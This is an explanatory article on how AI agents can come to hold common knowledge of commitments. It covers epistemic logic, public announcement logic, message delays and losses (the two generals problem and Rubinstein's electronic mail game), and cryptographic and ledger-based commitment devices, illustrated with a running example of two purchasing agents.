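# Public ledgers, cryptographic commitments and verifiable disclosure as sources of common knowledge among AI agents

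## Common knowledge and why agents need it to rely on a commitment

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use the concept to explain how people or machines act together when none of them controls the others.

AI agents are programs, most of them now built on language models, that negotiate, buy and enter agreements on behalf of a person or organisation, known as the agent's principal. An agent that relies on another agent's promise has to know that the promise exists and that it holds, and often what the other agent knows. Researchers have proposed public ledgers, cryptography and special hardware as ways to supply this knowledge. How well these work depends on what the relying agent needs to know. They may show that an agent made a statement without showing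 that the statement binds the agent, and even a binding statement may not settle what the agent will do.

### Knowledge, mutual knowledge and common knowledge

Under the usual formal definition, an agent knows a fact when the fact holds in every situation the agent considers possible, meaning every situation it cannot distinguish from the actual one. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of someone walking through a sunny San Francisco with no news from London. San Francisco is sunny in every situation the walker considers possible, so the walker knows that it is. London is sunny in some of those situations and rainy in others, so the walker does not know the weather there.

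This definition doesn't require an agent to have a mind. Fagin and colleagues ascribe knowledge to an agent from outside, based on the information that has reached it, and find it useful to ascribe knowledge even to wires, so the definition suits software. It is idealised, though, because it assumes an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which no real program does. A proof that ideal agents cannot know something therefore also applies to real ones, but a proof that they can know it may not.

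A group has *mutual knowledge* of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact, whether or not they know that the others do. This is the weakest kind of group knowledge considered here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else knows. When one student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

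Let M¹(F) mean "everyone knows F", M²(F) mean "everyone knows M¹(F)", and so on. F is common knowledge when Mⁿ(F) holds for every n ≥ 1.

David Lewis introduced the term "common knowledge" in *Convention* (1969) and argued that a convention has to be common knowledge among the people who follow it. Morris Friedell had already treated the idea mathematically in a 1967 technical report. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, replaced the endless list of conditions (everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on) with a single test. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every situation that can be reached from the actual one by a series of steps, where each step leads to a situation that at least one of the agents cannot tell from the one before.

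Aumann proved that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their later estimates for some event are common knowledge, then those estimates must be equal. Mutual knowledge of the estimates is not enough. For example, suppose two people are estimating the probability that the situation is 1 or 4, out of four equally likely situations numbered 1 to 4. The first person can tell only whether the situation is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the second can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. In situation 1, the first person's estimate is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3. Each knows the other's estimate, but they still disagree. The estimates are not common knowledge, because the second person cannot rule out situation 3, where the first would not know whether the second's estimate was 1/3 or 1.

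### Two purchasing agents

Two purchasing agents, A and B, work for different companies that could place a joint order. Each must decide whether to reserve capacity for the order or hold back, without seeing the other's decision. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are symmetric.

| A's choice | B reserves | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve, conditions good | 4 | 0 |
| Reserve, conditions bad | 0 | 0 |
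| Hold back, any conditions | 3 | 3 |

Let p be the probability that A assigns to "conditions are good and B reserves". Reserving yields 4 in that case and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 4p. Holding back is worth 3, so A reserves only if p is at least 3/4.

Two modest doubts can be enough to stop A. If A assigns a probability of 0.9 to conditions being good, and 0.8 to B reserving if they are, then p, the probability of both, is 0.72 and A holds back.

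A's estimate of B is harder to form because B applies the same threshold, reserving only if it assigns a probability of at least 3/4 to "conditions are good and A reserves". A's belief about B's action must therefore rest on a belief about B's belief about A's action, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the same regress in Thomas Schelling's example of a couple who lose each other in a department store, where each goes where the other will expect to be expected to go. Even if A and B are both certain that conditions are good, two outcomes are self-sustaining. Both reserve and get 4 if each expects the other to reserve, but both hold back and get 3 if each expects the other to hold back.

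### When a commitment changes a choice

A *commitment*, in the strategic sense, is a restriction that an agent places on its own later choices. Suppose conditions are good, both agents know it, and A binds itself irrevocably to reserve. If B never learns of this, B cannot tell whether A is bound or free, so it acts the same way in both cases. As Halpern and Moses (1990) put it in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, agents can base their actions only on their local information. If B was going to hold back, A has given up a certain payoff of 3 and gets 0.

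Agents can also make incompatible commitments when they cannot see each other's. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that each commit to demanding 60% of the same resource before either can verify the other's commitment.

Once B knows that A has irrevocably bound itself, one level of knowledge is enough for B, because B gets 4 for certain by reserving and 3 by holding back. But A had to decide earlier whether to bind itself. If B would otherwise hold back, binding was worthwhile for A only if A assigned a probability of at least 3/4 to B learning of the commitment in time and acting on it.

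More levels of knowledge matter when both agents still have a choice to make. Suppose conditions are good because the supplier has committed to a fixed price. A and B have both read the commitment, but each read it alone. A assigns probability 0.6 to B having read it, and an agent that has not read it holds back. Reserving is then worth at most 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 to A, less than the 3 it gets by holding back, so A holds back. B is in the same position and does the same. Both agents know of the commitment, yet each collects 3 when 4 was available. Aumann's test shows in two steps that the commitment is not common knowledge. A cannot rule out that B has not read it, and if B had not, B could not rule out that the supplier never made it.

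It does not help much to inform A alone. Say A discovers that B has read the undertaking, and B does not notice the discovery. B still gives only 0.6 to A's having read it and still holds back. If A is aware of B's doubt, A holds back too. How many levels a group needs depends on the task, and Halpern and Moses point out that in a network of separate computers some task distinguishes each level from the one below it. (Delays and lost messages make the upper levels hard to reach.)

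Common knowledge of the supplier's commitment would remove all of these doubts about who has read what. It would not settle the outcome, because if each agent expected the other to hold back, both would still do so. Common knowledge that both will reserve would settle it, but a price guarantee does not provide that, however public it is.

### The tools

A *digital signature* uses a pair of matched keys. The holder of the private key computes the signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from the matching private key and that exact message. B cannot learn from the signature who controls the key or whether anyone else has received the same promise.

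A *hash* is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and for the hashes in standard use, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. If A joins an offer to a secret random string and publishes the hash of the result, A has made a *cryptographic commitment*. A can reveal the offer later but cannot swap it for a different one, though A remains free not to honor it.

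A *ledger* is an append-only record that each participant keeps a copy of. On a *blockchain*, a consensus protocol (a set of rules for agreeing on the next entries) keeps the copies consistent. An entry has reached *finality* once it will stay on the ledger, either with certainty or with a stated probability.

*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) defines a *smart contract* as a piece of computer code with a unique address on a blockchain. The program runs as written and controls the assets placed in it, so A could deposit money that it returns only if A reserves. To use facts from outside the blockchain, such as the state of a supplier's order book, the program needs an *oracle*, a service that supplies them.

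With a *zero-knowledge proof*, B can convince A that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, B might prove that its account covers its share of the order while keeping the balance private.

*Attestation* is a signed report from hardware stating which program is running in a protected part of a machine. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes that two parties use it to check, before they sign, the software that will enforce their agreement. Anyone who relies on such a report also relies on the hardware's maker.

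### What AI agents add

People and companies can use all of these tools with one another, but software agents make some of the underlying problems worse and open up options that people do not have.

An operator can copy an agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that different instances of one model can serve different users and behave differently, so B may learn little about the next instance from a good experience with one. An operator can also start an instance for a single deal and end it afterwards. For this reason, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) treat the promises of such agents as "cheap talk" in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, and doubt that the agents' reputations are stable enough to sustain long-term reciprocity.

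Unlike people, AI agents can show each other their programs. In the talk *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer says that agents that can read each other's source code can cooperate in games where ordinary self-interested learners end up at the worst outcome. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists the practical obstacles, including code that nobody can fully inspect and code that its owner changes after the inspection.

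The agent also runs on a machine that someone else controls. Chan and colleagues observe that if a commitment consists of a change to the agent's weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, the user can still shut the agent down. Even if B has read every line of A's program, it may not know whether that program will be running when it is time to reserve.

### The case for commitment devices in cooperative AI

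Cooperative AI studies how AI can help people and machines improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places commitment among the capabilities the field most needs, because better information cannot fix every failure to cooperate. In its example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would rather both cooperate than both defect. The players already know everything about the game, so further talk changes nothing. But if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other player's best choice is to cooperate. A and B have an easier problem, because an agent that is sure that conditions are good and that its partner will reserve already wants to reserve.

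Conditional commitments like these are hard to construct, but Dafoe and colleagues suggest that smart contracts, cryptographic protocols and trusted hardware could support them without a central authority. Chan and colleagues expect software-based devices to be more fruitful in the short term than legal threats or social norms, because it is unclear how reliably language models respond to either. They think the main limit on these devices is the range of transactions a blockchain can carry out.

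Other agents still have to believe that a binding device will hold. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) calls a commitment credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through. It also warns that the power to make credible commitments can serve extortion as well as cooperation.

Ciliberto and colleagues argue that people have always been able to cooperate without knowing one another's intentions because contracts and the institutions behind them penalise breaches. The law does not generally recognise an AI agent as a person who can be liable for a breach, and the agent may have no reason of its own to care about damages. They conclude that enforcement has to prevent the breach, whatever the agent wants. If they are right, A need not know B's intentions as long as A knows what B cannot do. That would not remove the doubts in the supplier example,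 which concerned what each agent knew about the other's knowledge.

In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023), Sun and colleagues point out that existing work has focused on agents that can credibly commit to running certain source code. They ask whether it is realistic to assume agents can do this, what security properties real commitment devices would have, and whether AIs would still coordinate robustly given those properties.

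## When a public announcement creates common knowledge

In the supplier example, A and B had both read the same undertaking but held back because neither could tell what the other had read. A *public announcement* would have removed that doubt. It is a statement that every member of a group receives, and it is common knowledge among them that they all receive it. If the supplier reads its undertaking aloud on a call that both agents have openly joined, neither has reason to doubt that the other heard it.

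Public announcement logic describes mathematically how a public announcement changes what a group knows. Jan Plaza introduced it in 1989, and in 1997 Gerbrandy and Groeneveld published a version that also handles false statements. *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions* (Baltag, Moss and Solecki, 1999) extended it to messages that some members of the group miss, overhear or only suspect.

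### How an announcement changes what a group knows

The logic starts from a set of possible situations and specifies which of them each agent cannot tell apart. Announcing a statement φ removes every situation in which φ is false. Nothing else changes, so an agent that could not tell two of the remaining situations apart still cannot.

The formula [φ]ψ reads "after the public announcement of φ, ψ is true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) defines it as true in a situation if φ is false there, or if ψ is true there after the situations where φ is false are deleted. When φ is false, [φ]ψ holds whatever ψ is, because this logic allows only true announcements.

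Suppose there are only two possible situations. In one, the supplier is bound to its price and conditions are good. In the other, it is free to raise the price and conditions are bad. Neither A nor B can tell which is actual. The supplier is in fact bound and announces this publicly. The announcement deletes the second situation, so it becomes common knowledge that the supplier is bound. Publicly announcing any plain fact, meaning a statement that is not itself about anyone's knowledge, makes it common knowledge in the same way. This follows from Aumann's test, because the announcement deletes every situation where the fact is false, so no chain of steps can lead to one.

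The effect on one agent's knowledge follows a simple law. Writing K_A ψ for "A knows ψ":

[φ]K_A ψ ↔ (φ → K_A [φ]ψ)

A knows ψ after a truthful announcement of φ exactly when A knew beforehand that ψ would be true after the announcement. With this law and a few similar ones, a logician can translate any statement about what individuals know after an announcement into one about what they knew before it. Statements about common knowledge can't always be translated this way. Baltag and colleagues prove that a language with both announcements and common knowledge can express things that no statement about the group's earlier knowledge can.

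### Announcing what everyone already knows

The muddy children puzzle is the standard demonstration that an announcement can be useful even when it tells nobody a new fact. There are three children: Dan and Eve, who have mud on their foreheads, and Fay, who does not. Each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy", and then repeatedly asks the children to step forward if they know whether their own forehead is muddy. The children are honest and reason perfectly, and this is common knowledge.

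Each of them already knew what their father told them, because Dan could see Eve's mud, Eve could see Dan's, and Fay could see both. But until he announced it, it was only mutual knowledge.

Name each situation after the children who are muddy in it. There are eight: none, D, E, F, DE, DF, EF and DEF. The actual one is DE. Dan cannot tell DE from E, because he cannot see his own forehead. In E, Eve would see two clean faces, so she could not tell E from "none". So before the announcement, Dan does not know that Eve knows that someone is muddy. Their father's statement rules out "none", the last situation in that chain, and it becomes common knowledge that someone is muddy.

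When he first asks his question, nobody moves. If only one child were muddy, that child would have seen two clean faces and stepped forward. The children's failure to move therefore works as a public announcement that none of them yet knows they are muddy. It rules out situations D, E and F, leaving DE, DF, EF and DEF.

Dan had been unable to choose between DE and E. Now that E has been ruled out, he knows he is muddy, and Eve reaches the same conclusion about herself. Fay still cannot choose between DE and DEF. When their father asks again, Dan and Eve step forward and Fay stays where she is. This would happen only in DE, since nobody would move in DEF and a different pair would move in DF or EF. That rules out the other three situations, so Fay knows she is clean and steps forward at the third request.

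Without the father's first statement, all eight situations would remain possible, and no child would know the state of their own forehead. Hearing that nobody knows would rule out none of these situations, so repeating the question would never help.

### Messages that are not fully public

Deleting situations for everyone at once assumes that the statement is true and that every agent receives, understands and accepts it. It also assumes that all of this is common knowledge, because the updated model contains no situation in which an agent missed the message or doubted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the assumptions of truth and unquestioning acceptance unrealistic in many everyday situations.

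Baltag and colleagues relax the assumption about who receives a message by representing the message as a small model. The model specifies the events that might have taken place, the condition under which each can occur, and which events each agent considers possible. Each new situation is a pair made of an old situation and an event that could occur in it. An agent in one pair considers another pair possible if it considers both that pair's situation and its event possible. A public announcement is the simplest case, with one event that everyone recognises.

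A model of a private message needs two events: the message itself, and the non-event that the excluded agent believes occurred. Suppose the supplier is bound and writes only to A, while B assumes that nothing has happened. A now knows that the supplier is bound, but B doesn't know and wrongly believes that A doesn't either. A can work this out, so it expects B to hold back and holds back too. If the supplier then writes to B in the same way, without A suspecting it, both agents know that the supplier is bound, but each believes that the other doesn't know.

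Secrecy can also leave the excluded agent unable to make sense of what it hears later. Suppose that, after A alone receives the message, A openly announces, "I know that the supplier is bound." That statement is false in every situation B considered possible, so the update leaves B with no situation it considers possible. Baltag and colleagues describe the same problem in the case of a child who sleeps through a conversation. They say the child ought to suspect cheating or a mistake, but their logic does not model how she would recover.

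Doubt about delivery is a milder problem. Let the supplier's notice reach A for certain, while B's copy may get lost, and let both agents be aware of this. The copy does arrive. A and B both know that the supplier is bound, and B also knows that A knows it. But A cannot rule out that B's copy went missing, so the fact is not common knowledge, just as when each agent had read the undertaking alone. (A notice that reaches the two agents at different times leaves a similar gap.)

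How much this matters depends on the stakes. With the payoffs used earlier, A needs the probability that B will reserve to be at least 3/4. If 90% of copies arrive, and A expects B to reserve whenever B's copy arrives, A can expect 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 from reserving and 3 from holding back. Once B has its copy, it can expect A to reserve and get 4 by reserving too, so both could go ahead without common knowledge.

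Sometimes one agent sees that a message has passed without seeing what was in it. If B openly watches A open the supplier's reply, it becomes common knowledge that A knows whether the supplier is bound, though B still doesn't. Cases of open suspicion are harder to analyse. In one scenario from Baltag and colleagues, a child wakes up to what looks like the middle of a joint confession by the other two, and they see that she has noticed. It is then common knowledge that she suspects they talked. The analysis shows that it is not common knowledge that she suspects one of them of knowing he is dirty, although this seems to follow. Baltag and colleagues went through several versions of their formal description of the scenario before settling on one. Designers of channels between agents would be unwise to rely on intuition about who knows what after a partly visible message.

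### False announcements

Gerbrandy and Groeneveld's version of the logic, now known as believed announcement logic, drops the assumption that the announcement is true. It keeps every situation, but after φ is announced, each agent rules out those in which φ is false, even if the actual situation is one of them. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang point out in *True Lies* (2018) that agents then believe an announced fact whether or not it is true. When the announcement is true, the results are the same as under the original rule.

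Suppose the supplier is free to raise its price but publicly announces that it is bound. Each agent then believes that the supplier is bound, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Neither agent can tell from its own state that this is not the common knowledge a true announcement would have produced. If both reserve, both get 0 instead of the 3 they would have got by holding back. Making the false statement more public makes the damage worse here, because each agent's private doubts about the other would have kept both out of the deal.

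A false statement can also become true because people believe it. Ågotnes and colleagues describe two friends who are unsure whether to go to a party. Someone falsely tells each of them that the other is going, so both go. A broker could do the same to A and B by privately telling each that the other will reserve. If conditions are good and both agents believe the broker, they both reserve and each gets 4.

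In other cases a lie becomes true without anyone acting on it. Suppose conditions are bad, B has no firm belief either way, and someone announces, "Conditions are good, or B believes that they are." The statement is false. B knows it has no such belief, so it concludes that conditions must be good. This new belief makes the statement true, although conditions are still bad.

### Truths that do not survive being announced

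Announcing a true statement can make it false. Suppose conditions are good and A, which knows this, announces, "Conditions are good and B does not know it." Before the announcement, B considers two situations possible, one with good conditions and one with bad. The statement is false in the bad one, so the announcement rules that situation out. B now knows that conditions are good, which makes the second half of the statement false. It is now common knowledge that conditions are good and that B knows it.

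Sentences of this form are named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who noticed how odd it is to assert "p is true but I do not believe p". A can know that conditions are good and that B does not know it. B cannot know this whole sentence, because it would then know that conditions are good and also know that it did not know this. The children's first failure to step forward works in a similar way. It showed that nobody knew the state of their own forehead, which let Dan and Eve work out the state of theirs.

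A statement is *successful* if, whenever it is true, it stays true after its announcement. It is *self-refuting* if, whenever it is true, its announcement makes it false. Many statements are neither, because they stay true in some models and become false in others. A truthful public announcement is guaranteed to make a statement common knowledge only if the statement is successful.

Plain facts are successful. So are all positive statements, which logicians build from facts and denials of facts using only "and", "or" and "a given agent knows", as in "The supplier is bound and A knows it". Deleting situations leaves an agent with fewer possibilities, so it can add to this kind of knowledge but never take it away. A statement that something is common knowledge in the whole group is also successful. If it is true, it is true in every situation that a chain of steps can reach, so announcing it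 deletes none of them. A statement that something is common knowledge within only part of the group may not be successful, because the thing known may concern what outsiders know, and the announcement can change that.

Two successful statements can combine into an unsuccessful one. "Conditions are good" and "B does not know that conditions are good" are each successful, but together they make a Moore sentence, which becomes false once it is publicly announced.

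*Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic* (Holliday and Icard, 2010) proves that every failure has this source when there is a single introspective agent, meaning one that knows what it knows and what it does not know. For such an agent, any unsuccessful statement, however complicated, has a standard form in which some part joins a fact to a possibility that learning the fact may rule out. Without full introspection, statements can fail in other ways. For example, an agent that is unaware of its own ignorance can learn p just by being told, truthfully, that it does not know whether p.

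Several agents bring further ways to fail, even if all of them are introspective. Saraf and Sourabh (2012), in *Characterizing Successful Formulas*, show that "A knows that B considers p possible" can become false on being announced. Imagine three situations:

| Situation | Conditions | A cannot tell it from | B cannot tell it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bad | none | 2 |
| 2 | good | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | bad | 2 | none |

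The actual situation is 1, where A knows that B considers good conditions possible. In situation 2, A would not know this, because it could not rule out situation 3, where B knows that conditions are bad. Announcing "A knows that B considers good conditions possible" therefore eliminates situations 2 and 3. B is left with situation 1 and no longer considers good conditions possible, so it has learned something about the supplier just from hearing what A knew about B.

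Saraf and Sourabh also give a rule for statements that consist only of a string of "knows" and "considers possible" applied to a plain fact, with each agent appearing at most once. Such a statement is unsuccessful exactly when a "considers possible" falls inside a "knows". The rule fails when an agent appears twice, and they left the general case open. Checking a particular statement is possible in principle, but Holliday and Icard report that with several agents the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient general method for it.

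### Repeating an announcement

Agents often repeat themselves, and anyone can reread a notice on a public record. Yamada (2026), in *Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements*, corrected a conjecture by Ågotnes and colleagues about the patterns of truth and falsehood that repetition can produce. Successful statements stay true however often they are announced. Some self-refuting statements become true again at the second announcement, but any statement that is always false after both of the first two announcements stays false forever. Some lies that become true when announced turn false again when repeated.

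Yamada's *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026) proves that after enough announcements of a statement, possibly infinitely many, the model stops changing and the statement is common belief, though not necessarily common knowledge. The agents may believe it only because they no longer consider any situation possible, in which case they count as believing everything, including contradictions. This happens if A repeatedly announces "conditions are good and B does not know it". B learns from the first announcement that conditions are good, so the statement is already false when A repeats it, and the second update removes the last situation that either agent considered possible. Yamada shows that the same happens with every statement that repetition must eventually make false.

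The order of announcements can also matter. "B knows that conditions are good" can truthfully follow "Conditions are good", because the first announcement makes the second one true. If B starts out ignorant, reversing the order makes the opening statement false. Yamada (2026), in *Properties of Public Announcements as Operators*, shows that order never matters when both statements are plain facts. Yamada also proves that no later announcement can cancel an earlier one unless the earlier one changed nothing, so under these rules a retraction cannot bring back possibilities that agents have already discarded.

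### Announcing "I will reserve"

The rule treats every announcement as true. Suppose A publicly tells B, "I will reserve." Applied mechanically, the rule would delete every situation in which A holds back. B would then know that A will reserve, and would reserve too if conditions are good. But nothing in the logic explains why A's statement should be true.

The logic leaves out the parts of the exchange that could settle this. Ågotnes and colleagues note that announcement logics model an announcement's effect on its audience but not the agent making it. Baltag and colleagues also set intentions aside and deal with messages that change beliefs but not facts. The supplier's undertaking was a fact before anyone announced it, whereas A has yet to decide on its reservation and can still decide differently after speaking.

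If the channel is public in the full sense, the announcement makes it common knowledge only that A made the statement. This rules out the situations in which A kept silent, but leaves both those in which A will reserve and those in which A will hold back. B needs a probability of at least 3/4 that A will reserve, and the announcement alone does not establish that probability or A's sincerity, however many agents heard it.

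A could instead bind itself first and then announce that it is bound. That statement is about a present fact, so it is successful, and it becomes common knowledge if it is true and both agents accept it. B still needs a way to check that it is true.

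## Delays, lost messages and weaker forms of common knowledge

Unlike public announcements, messages between computers take varying amounts of time to arrive, and some never do. Halpern and Moses proved that under these conditions messages generally cannot make a fact common knowledge, even if they all arrive.

### Why everyone must learn at the same moment

Suppose a fact is not common knowledge between A and B at noon but is common knowledge one second later. When a fact is common knowledge, each agent knows that it is. A therefore knows at one second past noon that the fact is common knowledge, but could not have known this at noon, when it was false. An agent's knowledge depends only on the information it has received, so both A and B must have received new information during that second. The same argument applies to any interval, however short, so new common knowledge must arise for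 everyone at the same instant.

Uncertain delivery times prevent common knowledge. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) gives the example of a message that takes either one or two seconds to arrive.

Suppose A sends B a message that the supplier is bound, and it is common knowledge that delivery takes one second or two. The message is undated, so B can't tell how long it took. After two seconds, A knows that B has the message. If delivery took only one second, A won't know this until a second after the message arrives, so B has to wait that long before it knows that A knows. Delivery may instead have taken two seconds, in which case B's wait ends three seconds after sending, so A has to wait until then to know that B knows that A knows. Each further round of this reasoning takes another second, which is the difference between the fastest and slowest delivery. After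 an hour A and B have completed thousands of rounds, but common knowledge requires infinitely many.

The delay alone does not prevent common knowledge. If it were common knowledge that every message took exactly two seconds, A's message would become common knowledge two seconds after A sent it. The same would happen if A timestamped the message and both agents could read a single shared clock.

Replies don't help either. Gonczarowski and Moses show that two agents who keep writing to each other may learn how long a round trip takes, but not how long each leg takes. This uncertainty stops any new fact from becoming common knowledge.

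Halpern and Moses extend the result to any system with even slight uncertainty about when its parts start up and how long its messages take. They argue that this covers essentially all practical systems and also people, since two listeners never take in a sentence at exactly the same instant. So the supplier that read its undertaking aloud on a call did not, strictly speaking, make it common knowledge. Halpern and Moses still think agents can safely act as if they had common knowledge when nothing they will ever observe could contradict that assumption.

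### The two generals

Lost messages cause more serious trouble. In a standard puzzle, two generals are camped on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, and a general who attacks alone is defeated. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

The generals want a procedure that guarantees they attack together or not at all. They do not plan to attack unless a message gets through. Suppose such a procedure sometimes leads to an attack, and consider a case in which they attack with the fewest messages delivered. The general who sent the last of these messages could not tell whether it arrived, and so would have attacked even if it had been lost. The guarantee then requires the other general to attack too. The generals would therefore attack with one fewer message delivered, which contradicts the choice of case. So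 a procedure can meet the guarantee only if neither general ever attacks under it.

Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge. B learns from the first that A wants to attack, A learns from the reply that B knows this, and so on. The generals can reach any finite level if enough messages arrive, but Halpern and Moses prove that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack. Even when the attacks need not be simultaneous, no procedure can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will too.

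Halpern and Moses add that if messages usually arrive, it is easy to design a procedure under which, when one general attacks, the other very probably will too. A and B each need only a probability of 3/4 that conditions are good and the other will reserve, so they may not face the generals' problem.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that lost messages can stop agents from coordinating even when they are willing to take a calculated risk. His game can be adapted to A and B.

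Good and bad conditions are equally likely, and only A learns which hold. If they are good, A's computer automatically sends B's a notice. B's computer automatically confirms it, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message is lost independently with probability ε. As before, reserving yields 4 if conditions are good and both agents reserve, and 0 otherwise, while holding back yields 3.

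If conditions are bad, A holds back. If B receives nothing, either conditions are bad (probability 1/2) or they are good and the notice was lost (probability ε/2). B therefore puts the probability of good conditions at ε/(1 + ε), which is less than 1/2, and holds back.

Now suppose that conditions are good and A has received no confirmation. Either the notice was lost, which has probability ε, or it arrived and the confirmation was lost, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that A should give to the first explanation is

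ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε),

which is always more than 1/2. B holds back if the notice was lost, so reserving is worth less than 2 to A, and A holds back.

Next, suppose B has received the notice and confirmed it but has heard nothing more. By the same calculation, B assigns a probability of 1/(2 − ε) to its confirmation having been lost. In that case A is in the position just described and holds back, so B holds back too. By the same reasoning, A holds back if it has received one confirmation but no second one, and so on, so both agents hold back after any number of confirmations.

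Making the network more reliable doesn't change this. With a loss rate of 1%, an agent assigns a probability of about 0.503 to its last message having been lost. A lower loss rate brings this probability closer to 1/2 but never below it, because this explanation always requires one fewer message to get through than the alternative. The two agents may know that conditions are good and know many levels of each other's knowledge, yet each collects 3 when 4 was available. If good conditions were common knowledge, both reserving would be self-sustaining.

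The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through the same induction for a game in which an agent gains 2 if both agents make the risky choice and loses 4 if it alone does. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result still holds with more realistic timing and in some arrangements with more than two players. The survey *Common Knowledge and Interactive Behaviors* (2000) concludes from the game that common knowledge is essential for solving coordination problems.

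The result that A and B both hold back, however few messages are lost, depends heavily on the confirmations being automatic and endless. If A's computer sends the notice and B's sends nothing back, the case is like the earlier one in which B's copy of the supplier's notice might go missing. As long as no more than a quarter of messages are lost, A can reserve whenever conditions are good and B whenever the notice arrives, though both holding back is also self-sustaining.

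The Oxford thesis *Uncommon Knowledge* explains that Rubinstein proved a result of this kind for exchanges that the players expect to stop after a set number of messages. It also describes work by Binmore and Samuelson (2001) on players who choose whether to send messages and for whom attending to them takes effort. Coordinating after a few messages is then evolutionarily stable, but ignoring all messages is not. *Faulty Communication*, however, finds that the coordination failure may persist when players choose whether to communicate. Either way, designers of agent protocols should not assume that more confirmations are always better.

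### Weaker forms that real channels can supply

A fact is *Δ-common knowledge* when everyone will know it within time Δ, everyone will know within Δ that everyone will know it within Δ, and so on. This wording suits facts that stay true and agents that forget nothing. For the general case, Halpern and Moses define it as the weakest state X that satisfies

X ↔ E^Δ(φ ∧ X),

where E^Δ means that everyone comes to know the statement in brackets at some point in an interval of length Δ that includes the present.

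A channel can supply this if every message reaches everyone and all copies arrive within Δ of one another. Suppose the supplier broadcasts its undertaking and each copy takes between one and two seconds. When A's copy arrives, A knows that B's arrived less than a second ago or will arrive within the next second. A also knows that B will be able to reason in the same way. This is enough for tasks in which the agents must act within a second of each other, but not for tasks in which they must act at exactly the same time. Halpern and Moses compare the interval between arrivals to the short period when a database's sites have recorded different transactions.

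Facts that can change need more care, because Δ-common knowledge implies only that the fact is true at some time within Δ of the present. A price guarantee that lapsed a moment ago might still be Δ-common knowledge.

If messages are sure to arrive but can take arbitrarily long, no fixed Δ can bound the delay. A broadcast then produces only *eventual common knowledge*, in which everyone will eventually know the message, everyone will eventually know that everyone will eventually know it, and so on. This suits tasks that each agent must complete eventually, but it is little use to A and B if the supplier's offer has a deadline.

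Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Fernández González developed a logic of asynchronous announcements, in which messages go out to everyone but each agent reads them in its own time. An agent's beliefs depend on which messages it has read so far. For example, A may have read the notice that the supplier has bound itself while B has not yet read it.

*Time-stamped common knowledge* replaces "at the same moment" with "at the same reading on each agent's own clock". A fact is time-stamped common knowledge for a time T if every agent knows it when its own clock shows T, knows at that point that every agent knows it when their own clock shows T, and so on. Suppose no two clocks differ by more than half a second, delivery takes at most two seconds, and all of this is common knowledge. The supplier sends its undertaking when its clock shows noon and adds that the message will reach everyone by 2.5 seconds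 past noon on every clock. Each agent can then reserve when its own clock shows that time, and they will all act within half a second of each other.

The strength of this common knowledge depends on the agents' clocks. If the clocks always agree exactly, the fact is full common knowledge at time T. If they always agree to within Δ, it is Δ-common knowledge, and blockchains attain a variant of this. If each clock is guaranteed only to show T at some point, the fact is eventual common knowledge.

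### How much belief is enough

None of these forms works when messages may never arrive. Monderer and Samet proposed a probabilistic form for such cases in 1989. A fact is *common p-belief* when everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on.

For A and B, p = 7/8 is enough. Suppose it is common p-belief that conditions are good, and each agent plans to reserve whenever it believes with probability at least p that this shared state of belief holds. A gives a probability of at least p to conditions being good. It also gives a probability of at least p to the shared state, in which B reserves. Each of these can fail with a probability of at most 1 − p, so the probability that both are true is at least

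1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1.

A needs this to be at least 3/4, and it is if p is at least 7/8. The same goes for B.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the version with a single notice, if the notice arrives, good conditions are common (1 − ε)-belief. A loss rate of up to 1/8 meets the 7/8 test, but both could still reserve with a loss rate as high as 1/4, because A is certain about the conditions and unsure only whether the notice arrived.

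If A and B confirm each other's messages without limit, they never reach common 7/8-belief that conditions are good. Wherever the exchange stops, one agent thinks it probably stopped one message earlier. In that earlier case, the other agent would think it probably stopped one message before that, and so on back to the case in which B has heard nothing and thinks conditions are probably bad. A and B can therefore gain less from a thousand levels of knowledge than from one message that usually arrives.

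### Tying knowledge to sending and receiving

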